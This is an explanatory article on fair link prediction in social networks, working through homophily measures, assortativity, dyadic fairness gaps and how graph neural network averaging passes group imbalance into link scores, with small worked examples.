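# Homophily, the balance of edges within and between groups, and unfair link prediction

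## Graphs, social groups and the fairness of predicted links

Link prediction is the task of estimating which pairs with no recorded link in a network are likely to be linked already or to become linked. Social platforms use it to suggest friends and professional contacts. Link prediction relies on patterns in existing links. People tend to form ties with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily, so those patterns often reflect gender, ethnicity, religion or politics. A program that learns from them may then recommend women mainly to women and men mainly to men. Researchers who study fair link prediction examine how large this effect is and where in the network it comes from.

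### A network of eight people

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. In a social network, the nodes are people and the edges are recorded ties, such as friendships or jointly written papers. For example, a network of eight colleagues might have four women (Ada, Bea, Cleo and Dina) and four men (Emil, Finn, Gus and Hugo). Five ties are among the women (Ada–Bea, Ada–Cleo, Bea–Cleo, Bea–Dina, Cleo–Dina), four are among the men (Emil–Finn, Emil–Gus, Finn–Gus, Gus–Hugo), and three are between a woman and a man (Cleo–Emil, Dina–Emil, Dina–Finn).

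A node's degree is the number of edges that meet at it. Cleo has degree 4 and Hugo has degree 1. The adjacency matrix records the list of ties in a form a computer can work with. It has one row and one column per person, with a 1 where two people share an edge and a 0 elsewhere.

| | Ada | Bea | Cleo | Dina | Emil | Finn | Gus | Hugo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
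| **Bea** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Cleo** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Dina** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Emil** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Finn** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Gus** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Hugo** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Gender is the sensitive attribute here, the property that sorts the nodes into groups. *Fairness in Graph Mining*, a survey by Dong, Ma and colleagues (2022), classes as sensitive both the features that the law protects, such as race and gender, and those that users would rather not share, such as occupation and age. A within-group edge (many papers write "intra-edge") connects two people in the same group, and a between-group edge ("inter-edge") connects people in different groups.

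The eight colleagues have nine within-group edges and three between-group edges. These counts understate the imbalance, because there are 16 possible between-group edges and only 12 possible within-group edges. Three quarters of the possible within-group edges exist, compared with fewer than a fifth of the possible between-group edges. Several measures of homophily turn counts like these into a single number.

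Real networks are much emptier. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (Marey, Perez and colleagues, 2026) uses a network of 860 researchers in which an edge means a co-authored paper. The average researcher has about six co-authors, and fewer than one in a hundred possible pairs have an edge. A link predictor therefore has to find a few plausible ties among a very large number of implausible ones.

### Hiding edges and guessing them back

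Researchers test link predictors on known ties because they don't know which ties will form in the future. They hide some of the edges in a graph and train a model on the rest. The model scores a set of candidate pairs, some with a hidden edge and some with no edge. A good model ranks the hidden edges near the top.

Researchers choose the share of edges to hide by convention. Marey and colleagues train on 80% of the edges and test on the other 20%, treating the task as recommendation, with ten suggested contacts for each person. Kose and Shen (2024), in *FairWire*, also train on 80% but split the rest equally between a validation set, for tuning the model, and a test set.

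Suppose a researcher hides three of the twelve edges in the office network: Bea–Dina, Emil–Finn and Cleo–Emil. Two models train on the other nine and score eight candidate pairs. The scores are invented.

| Candidate pair | Kind of pair | Truly linked? | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bea–Dina | same group | yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Emil–Finn | same group | yes | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ada–Dina | same group | no | 0.75 | 0.30 |
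| Finn–Hugo | same group | no | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Cleo–Emil | different groups | yes | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Dina–Gus | different groups | no | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Ada–Emil | different groups | no | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Bea–Hugo | different groups | no | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The usual measure of accuracy is AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen true link above a randomly chosen non-link. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The table has three true links and five non-links, so there are 15 comparisons. Model X gets 14 right, for an AUC of 93%. Its one mistake is to score Ada–Dina, who have no tie, above Emil–Finn, who do. Model Y gets 13 right, or 87%. The calculation doesn't use gender, so a model can have an excellent AUC and still treat the two kinds of pair very differently.

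### Where a score comes from

Many link predictors start by giving every node an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Training adjusts the numbers until pairs with an edge get high scores and pairs without one get low scores.

The most common way to score a pair is the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Suppose Model X represents Bea as (2, 1), Dina as (1, 0.2) and Hugo as (−1.5, 0.8). The dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.2 for Bea and Dina, and 2 × (−1.5) + 1 × 0.8 = −2.2 for Bea and Hugo. Lists that point in roughly the same direction give a large positive number, and lists that point in opposed directions give a negative one. A standard squashing function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), then converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. It converts 2.2 to 0.90 and −2.2 to 0.10, which are the scores in the table. *FairDrop* (Spinelli, Scardapane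 and colleagues, 2021) scores every pair at once by applying the squashing function to the matrix of embeddings times its transpose.

Model X's training data did not include gender, yet the first number in each list is positive for Bea and Dina and negative for Hugo. In a network where most ties run within gender, a number that tracks gender helps to predict ties, so training is likely to produce one. Deleting the gender column from the data does not prevent this, because the pattern of edges carries the same information. *A Survey on Fairness for Machine Learning on Graphs* (Choudhary, Laclau and Largeron, 2022) lists two properties that a fair embedding should have. It should reflect the structure of the graph, so that linked nodes get similar numbers, and it should not let anyone recover the sensitive attribute. These two properties conflict most where the groups are most separate.

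### What might go wrong

The basic worry is that a recommender will help to divide an already somewhat divided network further. In *On Dyadic Fairness*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe a platform that mostly recommends users to others of the same religion or ethnic group, which increases segregation over the long run. This example motivates their work, but their experiments use stored friendship and citation networks, not a live platform. Choudhary and colleagues give the example of a link predictor that might suggest to political bloggers only blogs that share their politics.

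The stakes are more material on professional networks, because contacts pass on news of jobs. Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025), in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, cite a 2009 estimate that white women receive on average 33% fewer job leads. They attribute this to closed male circles that hold more leads and better-placed contacts. The estimate covers people's own acquaintances, not the effects of recommendation software, but it shows why a system that keeps recommending men to men could disadvantage women, even if it recommends women to women just as often.

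Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026) point to a further problem for small minorities, which is that feedback loops strengthen within-group connections at their expense. Their paper, *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, is a reproduction of the work by Mattos and colleagues.

Some job-related harms arise when people are matched to vacancies rather than to each other. Choudhary and colleagues report a study of the job platform XING that found less qualified men ranked above more qualified women. Job matching can also be drawn as a graph, with applicants on one side and vacancies on the other. But a vacancy has no gender, so a link between an applicant and a vacancy can't be classed as "same group" or "different group", and the measures below do not apply without some change.

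### Dyadic fairness and its two gaps

Li and colleagues proposed dyadic fairness, a criterion for pairs of people (dyads). It requires that predicted links not depend on whether the two people share a group, so same-group pairs and different-group pairs should receive predicted links at the same rate. The criterion adapts demographic parity, an older rule that applies to individuals. Under demographic parity, a university, for example, would admit men and women at the same rate.

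The statistical parity gap measures how far a model falls short of this. Write g(u, v) for the model's score for the pair u and v, and s for a person's group. Then

$$\Delta_{SP} = \big|\, \mathbb{E}[g(u,v) \mid s_u = s_v] - \mathbb{E}[g(u,v) \mid s_u \neq s_v] \,\big|$$

where E stands for the average over pairs of the stated kind. Many papers call the same quantity ΔDP, for demographic parity. Model X gives its four same-group pairs an average score of 0.65 and its four mixed pairs an average of 0.40, so its ΔSP is 0.25. The vertical bars discard the sign: a model that favoured mixed pairs by the same amount would also have a gap of 0.25.

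The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison, but only over pairs that truly have an edge:

$$\Delta_{EO} = \big|\, \mathbb{E}[g(u,v) \mid s_u = s_v,\ (u,v) \in \mathcal{E}] - \mathbb{E}[g(u,v) \mid s_u \neq s_v,\ (u,v) \in \mathcal{E}] \,\big|$$

with 𝓔 as the set of true edges. The idea is that a real tie should have the same chance of being found whichever groups it joins. Model X gives the two hidden same-group edges an average of 0.80 and the one hidden mixed edge a score of 0.80. Its ΔEO is zero.

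Model Y is the reverse case. Its average score is 0.50 for both same-group and mixed pairs, so ΔSP is zero and the model satisfies dyadic fairness exactly. But it scores the true same-group edges at 0.80 on average and the true mixed edge, between Cleo and Emil, at 0.50, so ΔEO is 0.30. Model Y reaches parity by scoring mixed pairs with no tie too high, while it scores Cleo and Emil too low.

| | AUC | ΔSP | ΔEO |
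|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 93% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Model Y | 87% | 0 | 0.30 |

The two gaps can differ because true links are not equally common among the two kinds of pair. A flawless predictor that gives every true edge in the office a score of 1 and every other pair a 0 has a ΔEO of zero. Its ΔSP, taken over all 28 pairs, is 0.75 − 0.19 = 0.56, which is the imbalance already present in the network. Researchers disagree about whether a model should have to correct for that imbalance, and about whether to pool woman–woman pairs with man–man pairs. A stricter rule would require equal rates for every combination of groups, but most work uses the weaker one, according to *Estimating Fair Graphs from Graph-Stationary Data* (2025).

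Three details decide whether figures from different papers are comparable, and they are easy to miss.

Some authors average the scores, as above, while others first turn each score into a yes or a no. *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* (Perez, Romero and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap on yes-or-no predictions. With a cut-off at 0.5, Model X predicts links for three of its four same-group pairs and one of its four mixed pairs, so its ΔSP doubles to 0.50 even though the model is unchanged.

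ΔSP also depends on the choice of candidate pairs. The formulas of Li and colleagues and of Kose and Shen average over pairs drawn evenly from the whole graph. Oldenburg and colleagues instead sample non-links so that each combination of groups makes up the same share of non-links as of true links. In such a candidate set, true links are equally common among within-group and between-group pairs, so the flawless predictor would have a ΔSP of zero instead of 0.56.

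Finally, the label ΔEO has two meanings. Spinelli and colleagues use it for equalised odds, a stricter test that also compares how often a model predicts an edge between pairs that have none. At the 0.5 cut-off, Model X wrongly predicts an edge for one of two unlinked same-group pairs and for none of three unlinked mixed pairs. Its equalised odds gap is therefore 0.50, although its equal opportunity gap is still zero.

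The two gaps differ on real data too. Kose and Shen trained a link predictor with no correction for fairness on Cora, a network of scientific articles joined by citations, with each article's subject category as the sensitive attribute. AUC was 94.4%, ΔSP was 27.0% and ΔEO was 9.1%. The model scored same-subject pairs much higher overall, but the difference was much smaller among pairs with a real citation between them. A good deal of the experimental evidence on fair link prediction comes from citation networks like Cora, where no person loses anything if a model scores a citation between two subjects too low.

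## Measuring the balance of edges within and between groups

The simplest measure of edge balance is the number of within-group edges divided by the number of between-group edges. For the eight office colleagues, this ratio is 9 to 3, or 3 to 1. But group sizes determine how many pairs of each kind exist, so the same ratio can mean different things in different networks.

Suppose a network of 100 people has four within-group edges for every between-group edge. If the two groups have 50 members each, there are 2,450 within-group pairs and 2,500 between-group pairs. Placing edges at random would give a ratio of about 1 to 1, so 4 to 1 indicates strong separation. If the groups have 90 and 10 members, there are 4,050 within-group pairs and 900 between-group pairs, and random placement would give 4.5 to 1. A ratio of 4 to 1 then means slightly more contact between the groups than expected by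 chance.

*On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks* (Karimi and Oliveira, 2022) analyses collaboration on the coding platform GitHub, where women are about 6% of the network. With groups of those sizes, within-group edges would outnumber between-group edges by roughly eight to one even if gender had no effect on who works with whom. The observed ratio is more than nine to one, which would look like near-total segregation without that baseline.

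Some studies still use raw counts. Perez and colleagues measure bias as the within-group share of all interactions, so 0.5 means equal numbers of within-group and between-group interactions. This is reasonable for following one network over time, because the groups stay the same size and any change in the share reflects a real change in mixing. But it is a poor way to compare networks, because their group sizes can differ. The E–I index (between-group edges minus within-group edges, divided by the total) has the same defect, because a score of 0 does not mean random mixing, as Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025) point out in *Homophily in Complex Networks*.

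### A graph of 100 nodes

Consider an invented graph with 100 nodes, 70 in one group and 30 in the other, and 500 edges.

| | Inside the larger group | Inside the smaller group | All within-group | Between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs | 2,415 | 435 | 2,850 | 2,100 |
| Edges | 300 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Link density (edges ÷ pairs) | 0.124 | 0.230 | 0.140 | 0.048 |
| Edges under uniform mixing | 244 | 44 | 288 | 212 |

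The raw balance is 4 to 1. Uniform mixing is the state in which every pair is equally likely to have an edge, whatever the groups of its two nodes. With 500 edges over 4,950 pairs, each pair would have about a 10% chance, and the expected balance would be 288 to 212, or 1.36 to 1. So part of the 4 to 1 comes from group sizes alone. The two parts separate cleanly:

$$\frac{\text{within-group edges}}{\text{between-group edges}} = \frac{\text{within-group pairs}}{\text{between-group pairs}} \times \frac{\text{within-group density}}{\text{between-group density}}$$

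or 4 ≈ 1.36 × 2.95. A same-group pair is about three times as likely to have an edge as a mixed pair, and that factor of three is what remains once group sizes are out of the way.

Each person has ten ties on average, but the 100 edges between the groups are shared among 70 people on one side and 30 on the other. Someone in the larger group therefore has, on average, between one and two ties to the other group, while someone in the smaller group has between three and four.

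Uniform mixing is the balance of edges expected by chance, but it is not necessarily the balance at which a link predictor is least biased.

### Opportunity, preference and other sources of homophily

Sociologists make a similar distinction. In *Birds of a Feather*, a review of the evidence on homophily, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) call the similarity that follows from the make-up of the pool of possible contacts "baseline homophily" and any similarity beyond that "inbreeding homophily". In the 100-node graph, 288 of the 400 within-group edges are baseline and the other 112 are inbreeding. Definitions of homophily as a departure from chance cover only the 112 inbreeding edges.

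Men and women are about equally numerous and share households, so the makeup of the population alone produces little separation by gender. Racial groups, by contrast, are unequal in size, and people also have far more ties within their own race than random choice would give. In one national survey in the United States, only 8% of adults with at least two confidants named someone of another race, less than a seventh of the diversity expected from random choice. This excess of ties within a group can be very large for small groups. Jews were under 2% of the US population, but 80% of Jewish marriages were to other Jews.

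How much homophily counts as baseline depends on the pool, which the researcher chooses. McPherson and colleagues cite figures showing that each membership in a voluntary association gave a man an average of 37 fellow members, eight of them women, and gave a woman 29, four of them men. A man who picks friends at random from his club will have mostly male friends. That homophily is all baseline if the pool is the club, but it counts as inbreeding if the pool is the town.

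The excess reflects more than personal preference. McPherson and colleagues warn in a footnote that their inbreeding homophily combines preference with the effects of clubs, schools and workplaces, and of other attributes that go along with the one under study. The review finds that structural causes usually outweigh personal choice when researchers compare the two directly. People meet those who live nearby, and people in the same neighbourhood are often alike in ethnicity and religion. Schools sort children by age, and 88% of third graders' friendships in one study were within their own grade. Employees form ties with others who do the same job, and many jobs are mostly male or mostly female. Family ties connect people of different sexes and ages, but rarely people of different races or religions.

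Studies of schoolchildren found that friendships across sex or race were more likely to end than friendships between similar children, so a network can also become more homophilous without anyone making a new friend. Recommendation software may be a more recent source of homophily.

A preference about one attribute can separate groups defined by another. *Explaining intersectional segregation in multi-attribute social networks* (Eminente, Omodei and Starnini, 2026) simulated a school of 60 students who had no racial preference but strongly preferred friends of their own gender. Women made up 92% of the Black students and 16% of the White students. Only 23% of friendships were cross-race, compared with 49% expected by chance. Anyone who measured only race would have wrongly concluded that the students were avoiding friends of another race.

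Eminente and colleagues then examined friendships in 139 school classes in England, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. In every class, a model with both sex and migration background described the friendships better than one with migration background alone. In the 69 classes that their model fitted well enough for further analysis, leaving out sex tended to inflate the estimated preference for friends of the same background, especially when the two attributes were strongly correlated. This matters more for explaining why a network is homophilous than for link prediction, because a link predictor learns from the edges whatever their cause.

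### The assortativity coefficient

Most work on networks reduces the excess to a single number, and the usual choice is the assortativity coefficient that Newman set out in *Mixing patterns in networks* in 2003. For a network with undirected edges it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k e_{kk} - \sum_k a_k^2}{1 - \sum_k a_k^2}$$

Here e_kk is the fraction of all edges that join two nodes of group k. Every edge has two ends, and a_k is the fraction of all edge ends that belong to nodes of group k.

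For the 100-node graph, 300 of the 500 edges lie inside the larger group and 100 inside the smaller, so the two values of e are 0.6 and 0.2, with a sum of 0.8. There are 1,000 edge ends. The larger group has 2 × 300 + 100 = 700 of them and the smaller has 2 × 100 + 100 = 300, so the values of a are 0.7 and 0.3. The sum of their squares is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and

$$r = \frac{0.8 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} = \frac{0.22}{0.42} = 0.52$$

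If edge ends were paired at random, we would expect a within-group share of 0.58. The numerator is the excess over that share, and the denominator is the largest possible excess. The value of r is 0 when groups make no difference and 1 when no edge crosses between them, so an r of 0.52 means the graph is about halfway between random wiring and complete separation.

Negative values mean that edges connect different groups more often than expected by chance. The lowest possible value is −1 for two groups but closer to zero for several, because random wiring among many groups already connects mostly nodes from different groups. With four groups that have equal shares of the edge ends, the minimum is −0.33.

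Newman's example is a 1992 study of heterosexual partnerships in San Francisco. About 74% of the partnerships were between people in the same racial or ethnic category, compared with 31% expected from random pairing, which gives r = 0.62. To check that this value is not an accident of a small sample, Newman removes each edge in turn and recalculates r, which gives a standard error of 0.014.

### Two meanings of chance

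Uniform mixing and the assortativity coefficient r use different baselines. Uniform mixing gives every pair of nodes the same chance of an edge. The baseline in r comes from cutting every edge in half and rejoining the ends at random, which changes nodes' neighbors but keeps their degrees.

The choice of baseline hardly matters in the 100-node graph, where both groups have an average degree of 10. The expected number of within-group edges is 288 under uniform mixing and 290 under Newman's baseline. The choice matters a great deal when one group has more ties per person. The table below compares the original graph (A) with two variants that move edges from the smaller group to the larger but keep the same groups and the same numbers of edges within groups (400) and between them (100). The "uniform-mixing index" column uses Newman's formula with the uniform-mixing share, 0.576, in place of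 0.58.

| | Edges inside larger / inside smaller / between | Average degree, larger / smaller | Uniform-mixing index | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph A | 300 / 100 / 100 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Graph B | 380 / 20 / 100 | 12.3 / 4.7 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Graph C | 400 / 0 / 100 | 12.9 / 3.3 | 0.53 | −0.11 |

All three graphs have a raw balance of 4 to 1 and densities of 0.140 and 0.048, but r falls from 0.52 to below zero. In Graph B the smaller group has only 14% of the edge ends, so rejoining all the ends at random would give 120 between-group edges, not many more than the 100 that exist. In Graph C no two members of the smaller group are tied to each other, and r is negative because the network has fewer within-group edges than expected from its degrees.

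Keeping degrees in the baseline makes sense if the aim is to infer how strongly people favour their own kind. This preference gives people in the larger group more suitable contacts to choose from, so they end up with more ties. Eminente and colleagues show that a baseline giving everyone the same number of ties counts these extra ties as segregation. In their model, when a minority is 20% of the population and the true strength of preference is 0.60, that baseline gives an estimate of 0.67.

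For the statistical parity gap, though, uniform mixing is the closer match. A perfect predictor would have a ΔSP over all pairs of 0.140 − 0.048 = 0.09 in each of Graphs A, B and C. Someone who looked only at r would expect three very different results. Marey and colleagues use assortativity to measure homophily but sensibly record the difference in degree between groups separately.

### Rival indices and their critics

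The Coleman index, from 1958, uses a baseline between these two. It assumes that each person keeps their number of ties but is equally likely to pick anyone else as a partner, however popular. It gives 0.53, 0.44 and 0.42 for Graphs A, B and C. Eminente and colleagues prefer it because it recovers the true preference exactly when only one attribute affects ties. In the example with a 20% minority, it gives the true value of 0.60, while Newman's r gives 0.44.

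Karimi and Oliveira mainly object to that shortfall. They generated networks in which a same-group pair was always four times as likely to link as a mixed pair, and varied only the size of the minority. With equal groups r was 0.6, and it fell towards zero as the minority shrank. They propose adjusted assortativity, which divides each entry e_ij by the product of the two groups' population shares, rescales the entries to add up to 1, and then applies the usual formula. On GitHub this raises the coefficient from 0.04 to about 0.15. Among computer scientists who publish together, r rose from 0.06 in 1980 to 0.10 in 2010, while the share of women rose from 11% to 21%. The adjusted figure stayed at around 0.15, so the rise in r need not mean that gender had come to matter more.

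The criticism is right if r is supposed to measure a tendency, but less clearly right if r is supposed to describe the resulting network. Suppose the minority is 5% of the population and same-group pairs are still four times as likely to link. Only about 17% of a minority member's ties will be to their own group, because the group is so small. This network isn't split into two camps, and an r of 0.16 describes it better than an adjusted value of 0.6.

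Both versions are also limited because a single number can't show that two groups behave differently. Karimi and Oliveira give a case in which the minority strongly favours its own members and the majority strongly favours outsiders, yet both coefficients are zero. Graph B has a milder form of the problem. People in the smaller group link to each other at a density of 0.046 and to the larger group at 0.048, so they show no favouritism, and all of the excess comes from the larger group. Reporting the density for each combination of groups avoids this problem.

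Other indices have other weaknesses. Saxena and colleagues list sixteen indices, including an odds ratio that compares the odds of an edge in a same-group pair with the odds in a mixed pair. It is 3.3 for the 100-node graph. Nodes with no edges can distort this ratio, though group sizes don't. *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (2022) compares four indices on five desirable properties, and none has all five.

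*Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) proves that some desirable properties of a homophily index contradict each other. For example, an index should take the same neutral value on every network that matches its random baseline, and it should take its lowest value whenever all edges run between groups. Suppose that in a network of one-way ties, such as requests for advice, every tie runs from a man to a woman. If the ties are rewired at random but each person still sends and receives the same number, every tie still runs from a man to a woman. The network is therefore as mixed as it could be and also exactly what chance would produce, so no index can satisfy both requirements. Newman's coefficient, in its version for one-way ties, is zero for this network.

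## How graph neural networks pass edge imbalance into link scores

Many link predictors use a graph neural network, which builds each node's embedding partly from its neighbours' embeddings. In a homophilous network, most of a node's neighbours belong to its own group, so the edge balance affects the embeddings and therefore the link scores.

### One layer, step by step

A graph neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes one embedding per node and produces a new one in three steps.

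1. Aggregation: the layer averages the embeddings of a node's neighbours, usually counting the node itself as one of them.
2. Weighting: it multiplies the average by a matrix of weights. Training sets these weights, and they are the same for every node.
3. Nonlinearity: it applies a simple function to each number. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

In symbols, a layer is

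$$H' = \rho\,(D^{-1} A H W)$$

Here H holds the embeddings, one row per node, and A is the adjacency matrix with an extra 1 for each node's link to itself. D⁻¹ divides each row of A by its number of nonzero entries, W is the matrix of weights and ρ is the nonlinearity. After the last layer, the model scores a pair of nodes by taking the dot product of their embeddings and applying the squashing function.

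Suppose each of the eight office colleagues starts with one number, 1 for the women and −1 for the men, perhaps because it records an interest that tracks gender. Dina has ties to Bea, Cleo, Emil and Finn, so averaging her number with theirs gives (1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/5 = 0.2. Ada has ties only to women and stays at 1, while Hugo has a tie only to Gus and stays at −1. Multiplying by a weight of 2 gives 0.4 for Dina, 2 for Ada and −2 for Hugo, and ReLU turns the −2 into 0. The dot product is 0.8 for Ada and Dina, which gives a score of 0.69, and 0 for Dina and Hugo, which gives 0.50.

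A second layer repeats the three steps with its own weights, so it also brings in information from the neighbours of neighbours. Some networks replace the plain average with a weighted average that either gives less weight to neighbours with many edges or uses weights the model learns. The analysis below is for the plain average.

### How averaging changes the gap between groups

Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the average embeddings of two groups, and let β be the share of a node's neighbours that belong to the other group. If everyone in a group had the same embedding, aggregation would give a node in group 0 the embedding

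$$(1-\beta)\,\mu_0 + \beta\,\mu_1 = \mu_0 + \beta\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

The node moves towards the other group's average by a fraction β of the distance. Write x₀ for the average of β over group 0 and x₁ for its average over group 1. The mean of group 0 moves by a fraction x₀ of the distance and the mean of group 1 comes the other way by a fraction x₁, so

$$\mu_0' - \mu_1' = (1 - x_0 - x_1)(\mu_0 - \mu_1)$$

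If each person in the office counts as their own neighbour, the women's average share of male neighbours is 0.15 and the men's average share of female neighbours is 0.1625. The multiplier is 0.6875, so the gap between the women's mean and the men's mean falls from 2 to 1.375.

Members of a real group differ, and a node's neighbours may not be typical of their groups. Li and colleagues show that this adds an error of at most 2√M·σ, where M is the length of the embeddings and σ is the most that any number in an embedding differs from its group's mean. They illustrate this with an eight-node graph in which the groups start 20 apart. With a multiplier of 0.57, the predicted gap after averaging is 11.3, and the actual gap is 12.3.

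In the 100-node graph, 100 of the larger group's 700 edge ends belong to between-group edges, as do 100 of the smaller group's 300. The shares are therefore about 0.14 and 0.33, and the multiplier is 0.52, which is also the graph's assortativity coefficient. To see why they agree, let b be the between-group fraction of all edges and let a₀ and a₁ be the two groups' fractions of the edge ends. Then x₀ = b/(2a₀) and x₁ = b/(2a₁). Since a₀ and a₁ add up to 1,

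$$1 - x_0 - x_1 = 1 - \frac{b}{2a_0a_1} = r$$

The last step uses a simplified form of Newman's formula for two groups. The equality holds only if, within each group, members with many ties and members with few have the same share of between-group neighbours on average, because the shares x₀ and x₁ count every node once, whereas r counts every edge end once. Counting each node as its own neighbour raises the multiplier slightly, to 0.57 if everyone has ten ties.

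This gives r a role that the raw edge counts do not have. Graphs A, B and C have the same edge balance, but one round of averaging multiplies the gap between group means by about 0.52 in A, 0.17 in B and −0.11 in C. In Graph C, the smaller group's members have ties only to the larger group, so averaging moves their mean to the larger group's previous mean.

### From group means to link scores

Li and colleagues connect the group means to dyadic fairness in their Proposition 4.1. It covers scores of the form vᵀΣu, where v and u are the two embeddings and Σ is a positive-definite matrix that can stretch some directions more than others. The ordinary dot product is the case in which Σ stretches nothing. If no embedding is longer than Q, then

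$$\Delta_{SP} \le Q\,\lVert\Sigma\rVert\,\lVert\mu_0 - \mu_1\rVert$$

where ‖Σ‖ is the most by which Σ can stretch a vector, and equals 1 for the ordinary dot product. If the two means coincide, the gap is zero.

The proof relies on the fact that the average dot product between two groups equals the dot product of their means. For groups of equal size, this implies that same-group pairs score higher than mixed pairs by exactly half the squared distance between the means. In the office example, that difference in scores is 2 before averaging and 0.95 after. Because the distance is squared, multiplying it by 0.69 cuts the difference in scores by more than half.

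The proposition applies to the raw dot product, before the squashing function turns it into a probability. Kariotakis and Konar (2026) point out this limitation in *FairProp*. Suppose half of one group has the embedding −1 and the other half has 5, while everyone in an equally large second group has 2. Both groups have a mean of 2, so the average dot product is 4 for every combination of groups. After squashing, same-group pairs average 0.71 and mixed pairs 0.56. ΔSP is therefore 0.15 even though the means are equal, because the squashing function flattens very high and very low scores. Kariotakis and Konar prove a bound for the squashed score, for any number of groups, that adds a term for the spread within each group to the term for the distance between means.

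### Li and colleagues' theorem

Theorem 4.1 bounds the distance between group means after one round of averaging, using quantities that are easy to read off a graph:

$$\alpha_{\min}\lVert\mu_0-\mu_1\rVert_\infty - 2\sigma \;\le\; \lVert\mu_0'-\mu_1'\rVert_2 \;\le\; \alpha_{\max}\lVert\mu_0-\mu_1\rVert_2 + 2\sqrt{M}\,\sigma$$

The subscript 2 marks ordinary length and the subscript ∞ marks the largest single entry. If the left side is negative, zero takes its place. The coefficients α_min and α_max are the smaller and the larger of

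$$\alpha_1 = \left|1 - \frac{m}{D_{\max}}\left(\frac{1}{|S_0|}+\frac{1}{|S_1|}\right)\right|, \qquad \alpha_2 = \left|1 - \frac{|\tilde S_0|}{|S_0|} - \frac{|\tilde S_1|}{|S_1|}\right|$$

Here m is the number of between-group edges (or their total weight), D_max is the largest degree in the graph, |S₀| and |S₁| are the sizes of the groups, and |S̃₀| and |S̃₁| are the numbers of nodes in each group with at least one between-group edge.

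The coefficients α₁ and α₂ both come from replacing x₀ + x₁ in the multiplier 1 − x₀ − x₁ with an estimate. For α₁, each node's number of between-group edges is divided by the largest degree in the graph instead of the node's own degree. This never overstates a node's share of between-group edges, so it gives a lower bound on x₀ + x₁. For α₂, a node with any between-group neighbour is treated as having only between-group neighbours, which gives an upper bound. The true multiplier therefore lies between α₂ and α₁.

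The office has three between-group edges and a largest degree of 5, counting self-links. The lower estimate of x₀ + x₁ is therefore 3/5 × (1/4 + 1/4) = 0.3. Two of the four women and two of the four men have a tie to the other gender, so the upper estimate is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. These estimates place the multiplier between 0 and 0.7, and its actual value is 0.69.

The bounds are much looser in networks with a few very popular people. If one person in the 100-node graph had 40 ties, α₁ would rise to 0.88, even if the multiplier stayed close to 0.52. Most social networks have such people, so α₁ can be near 1 even when averaging brings the groups much closer together.

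The lower bound can fail when one estimate of x₀ + x₁ is below 1 and the other is above it, because the multiplier could then be zero even though neither coefficient is. For example, suppose a network consists of a woman and a man who know each other, and a separate circle of two women and two men who all know each other. If people count as their own neighbours, everyone has equal numbers of female and male neighbours. If all the women start with one embedding and all the men with another, averaging gives all six people the same embedding and the gap disappears. But α₁ is 1/6 and α₂ is 1, so the theorem would require a gap of at least a sixth of the original. The upper bound, which Li and colleagues use to design their method for reweighting edges, does not have this problem.

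### Too many between-group edges

More between-group edges do not always help. The multiplier falls as x₀ + x₁ rises from 0 to 1, but beyond 1 it turns negative and grows in magnitude.

Li and colleagues' extreme case is the complete bipartite graph, in which every node has an edge to every member of the other group and none to its own. Leaving out self-links, both shares are 1 and the multiplier is −1. Averaging gives every woman the men's mean and every man the women's mean, so the group means swap places and stay equally far apart. A dot product of the new embeddings therefore favors same-group pairs as much as before, even though the graph has no same-group edges.

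That result is odd for a link predictor, since the predictor would recommend the kind of tie that nobody in the network has. Training could correct it by choosing other weights or another scoring rule. The example shows that adding between-group edges reduces the gap through the averaging step only up to a point, which depends on the sizes and degrees of the groups.

### Why a smaller gap can mean a stronger group signal

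In most networks, then, averaging brings the groups closer together, yet many papers report the opposite. In *Chasing Fairness in Graphs*, Jiang, Han and colleagues write that graph neural networks are less fair than neural networks that ignore the graph because aggregating neighbours amplifies bias. Kose and Shen (2022), in *Fair Node Representation Learning via Adaptive Data Augmentation*, likewise write that using the graph amplifies existing bias as well as passing it on.

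The two claims are compatible because averaging also reduces the differences within each group. Groups are easier to tell apart when the distance between their means is large relative to the spread within them. If the spread shrinks faster than the distance, the groups overlap less even though their means are closer.

Suppose everyone has ten neighbours and each embedding is a single number. The group means are 1 apart and the standard deviation within each group is 1. Averaging ten independent values divides the variance by ten, so the standard deviation falls to 1/√10, or 0.32. With the 100-node graph's multiplier, the distance between the means falls only to 0.52.

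| | Before averaging | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between group means | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Standard deviation within groups | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Distance ÷ standard deviation | 1.00 | 1.66 |
| People whose group a midpoint cut-off identifies | 69% | 80% |
| Correlation between group and embedding | 0.42 | 0.60 |

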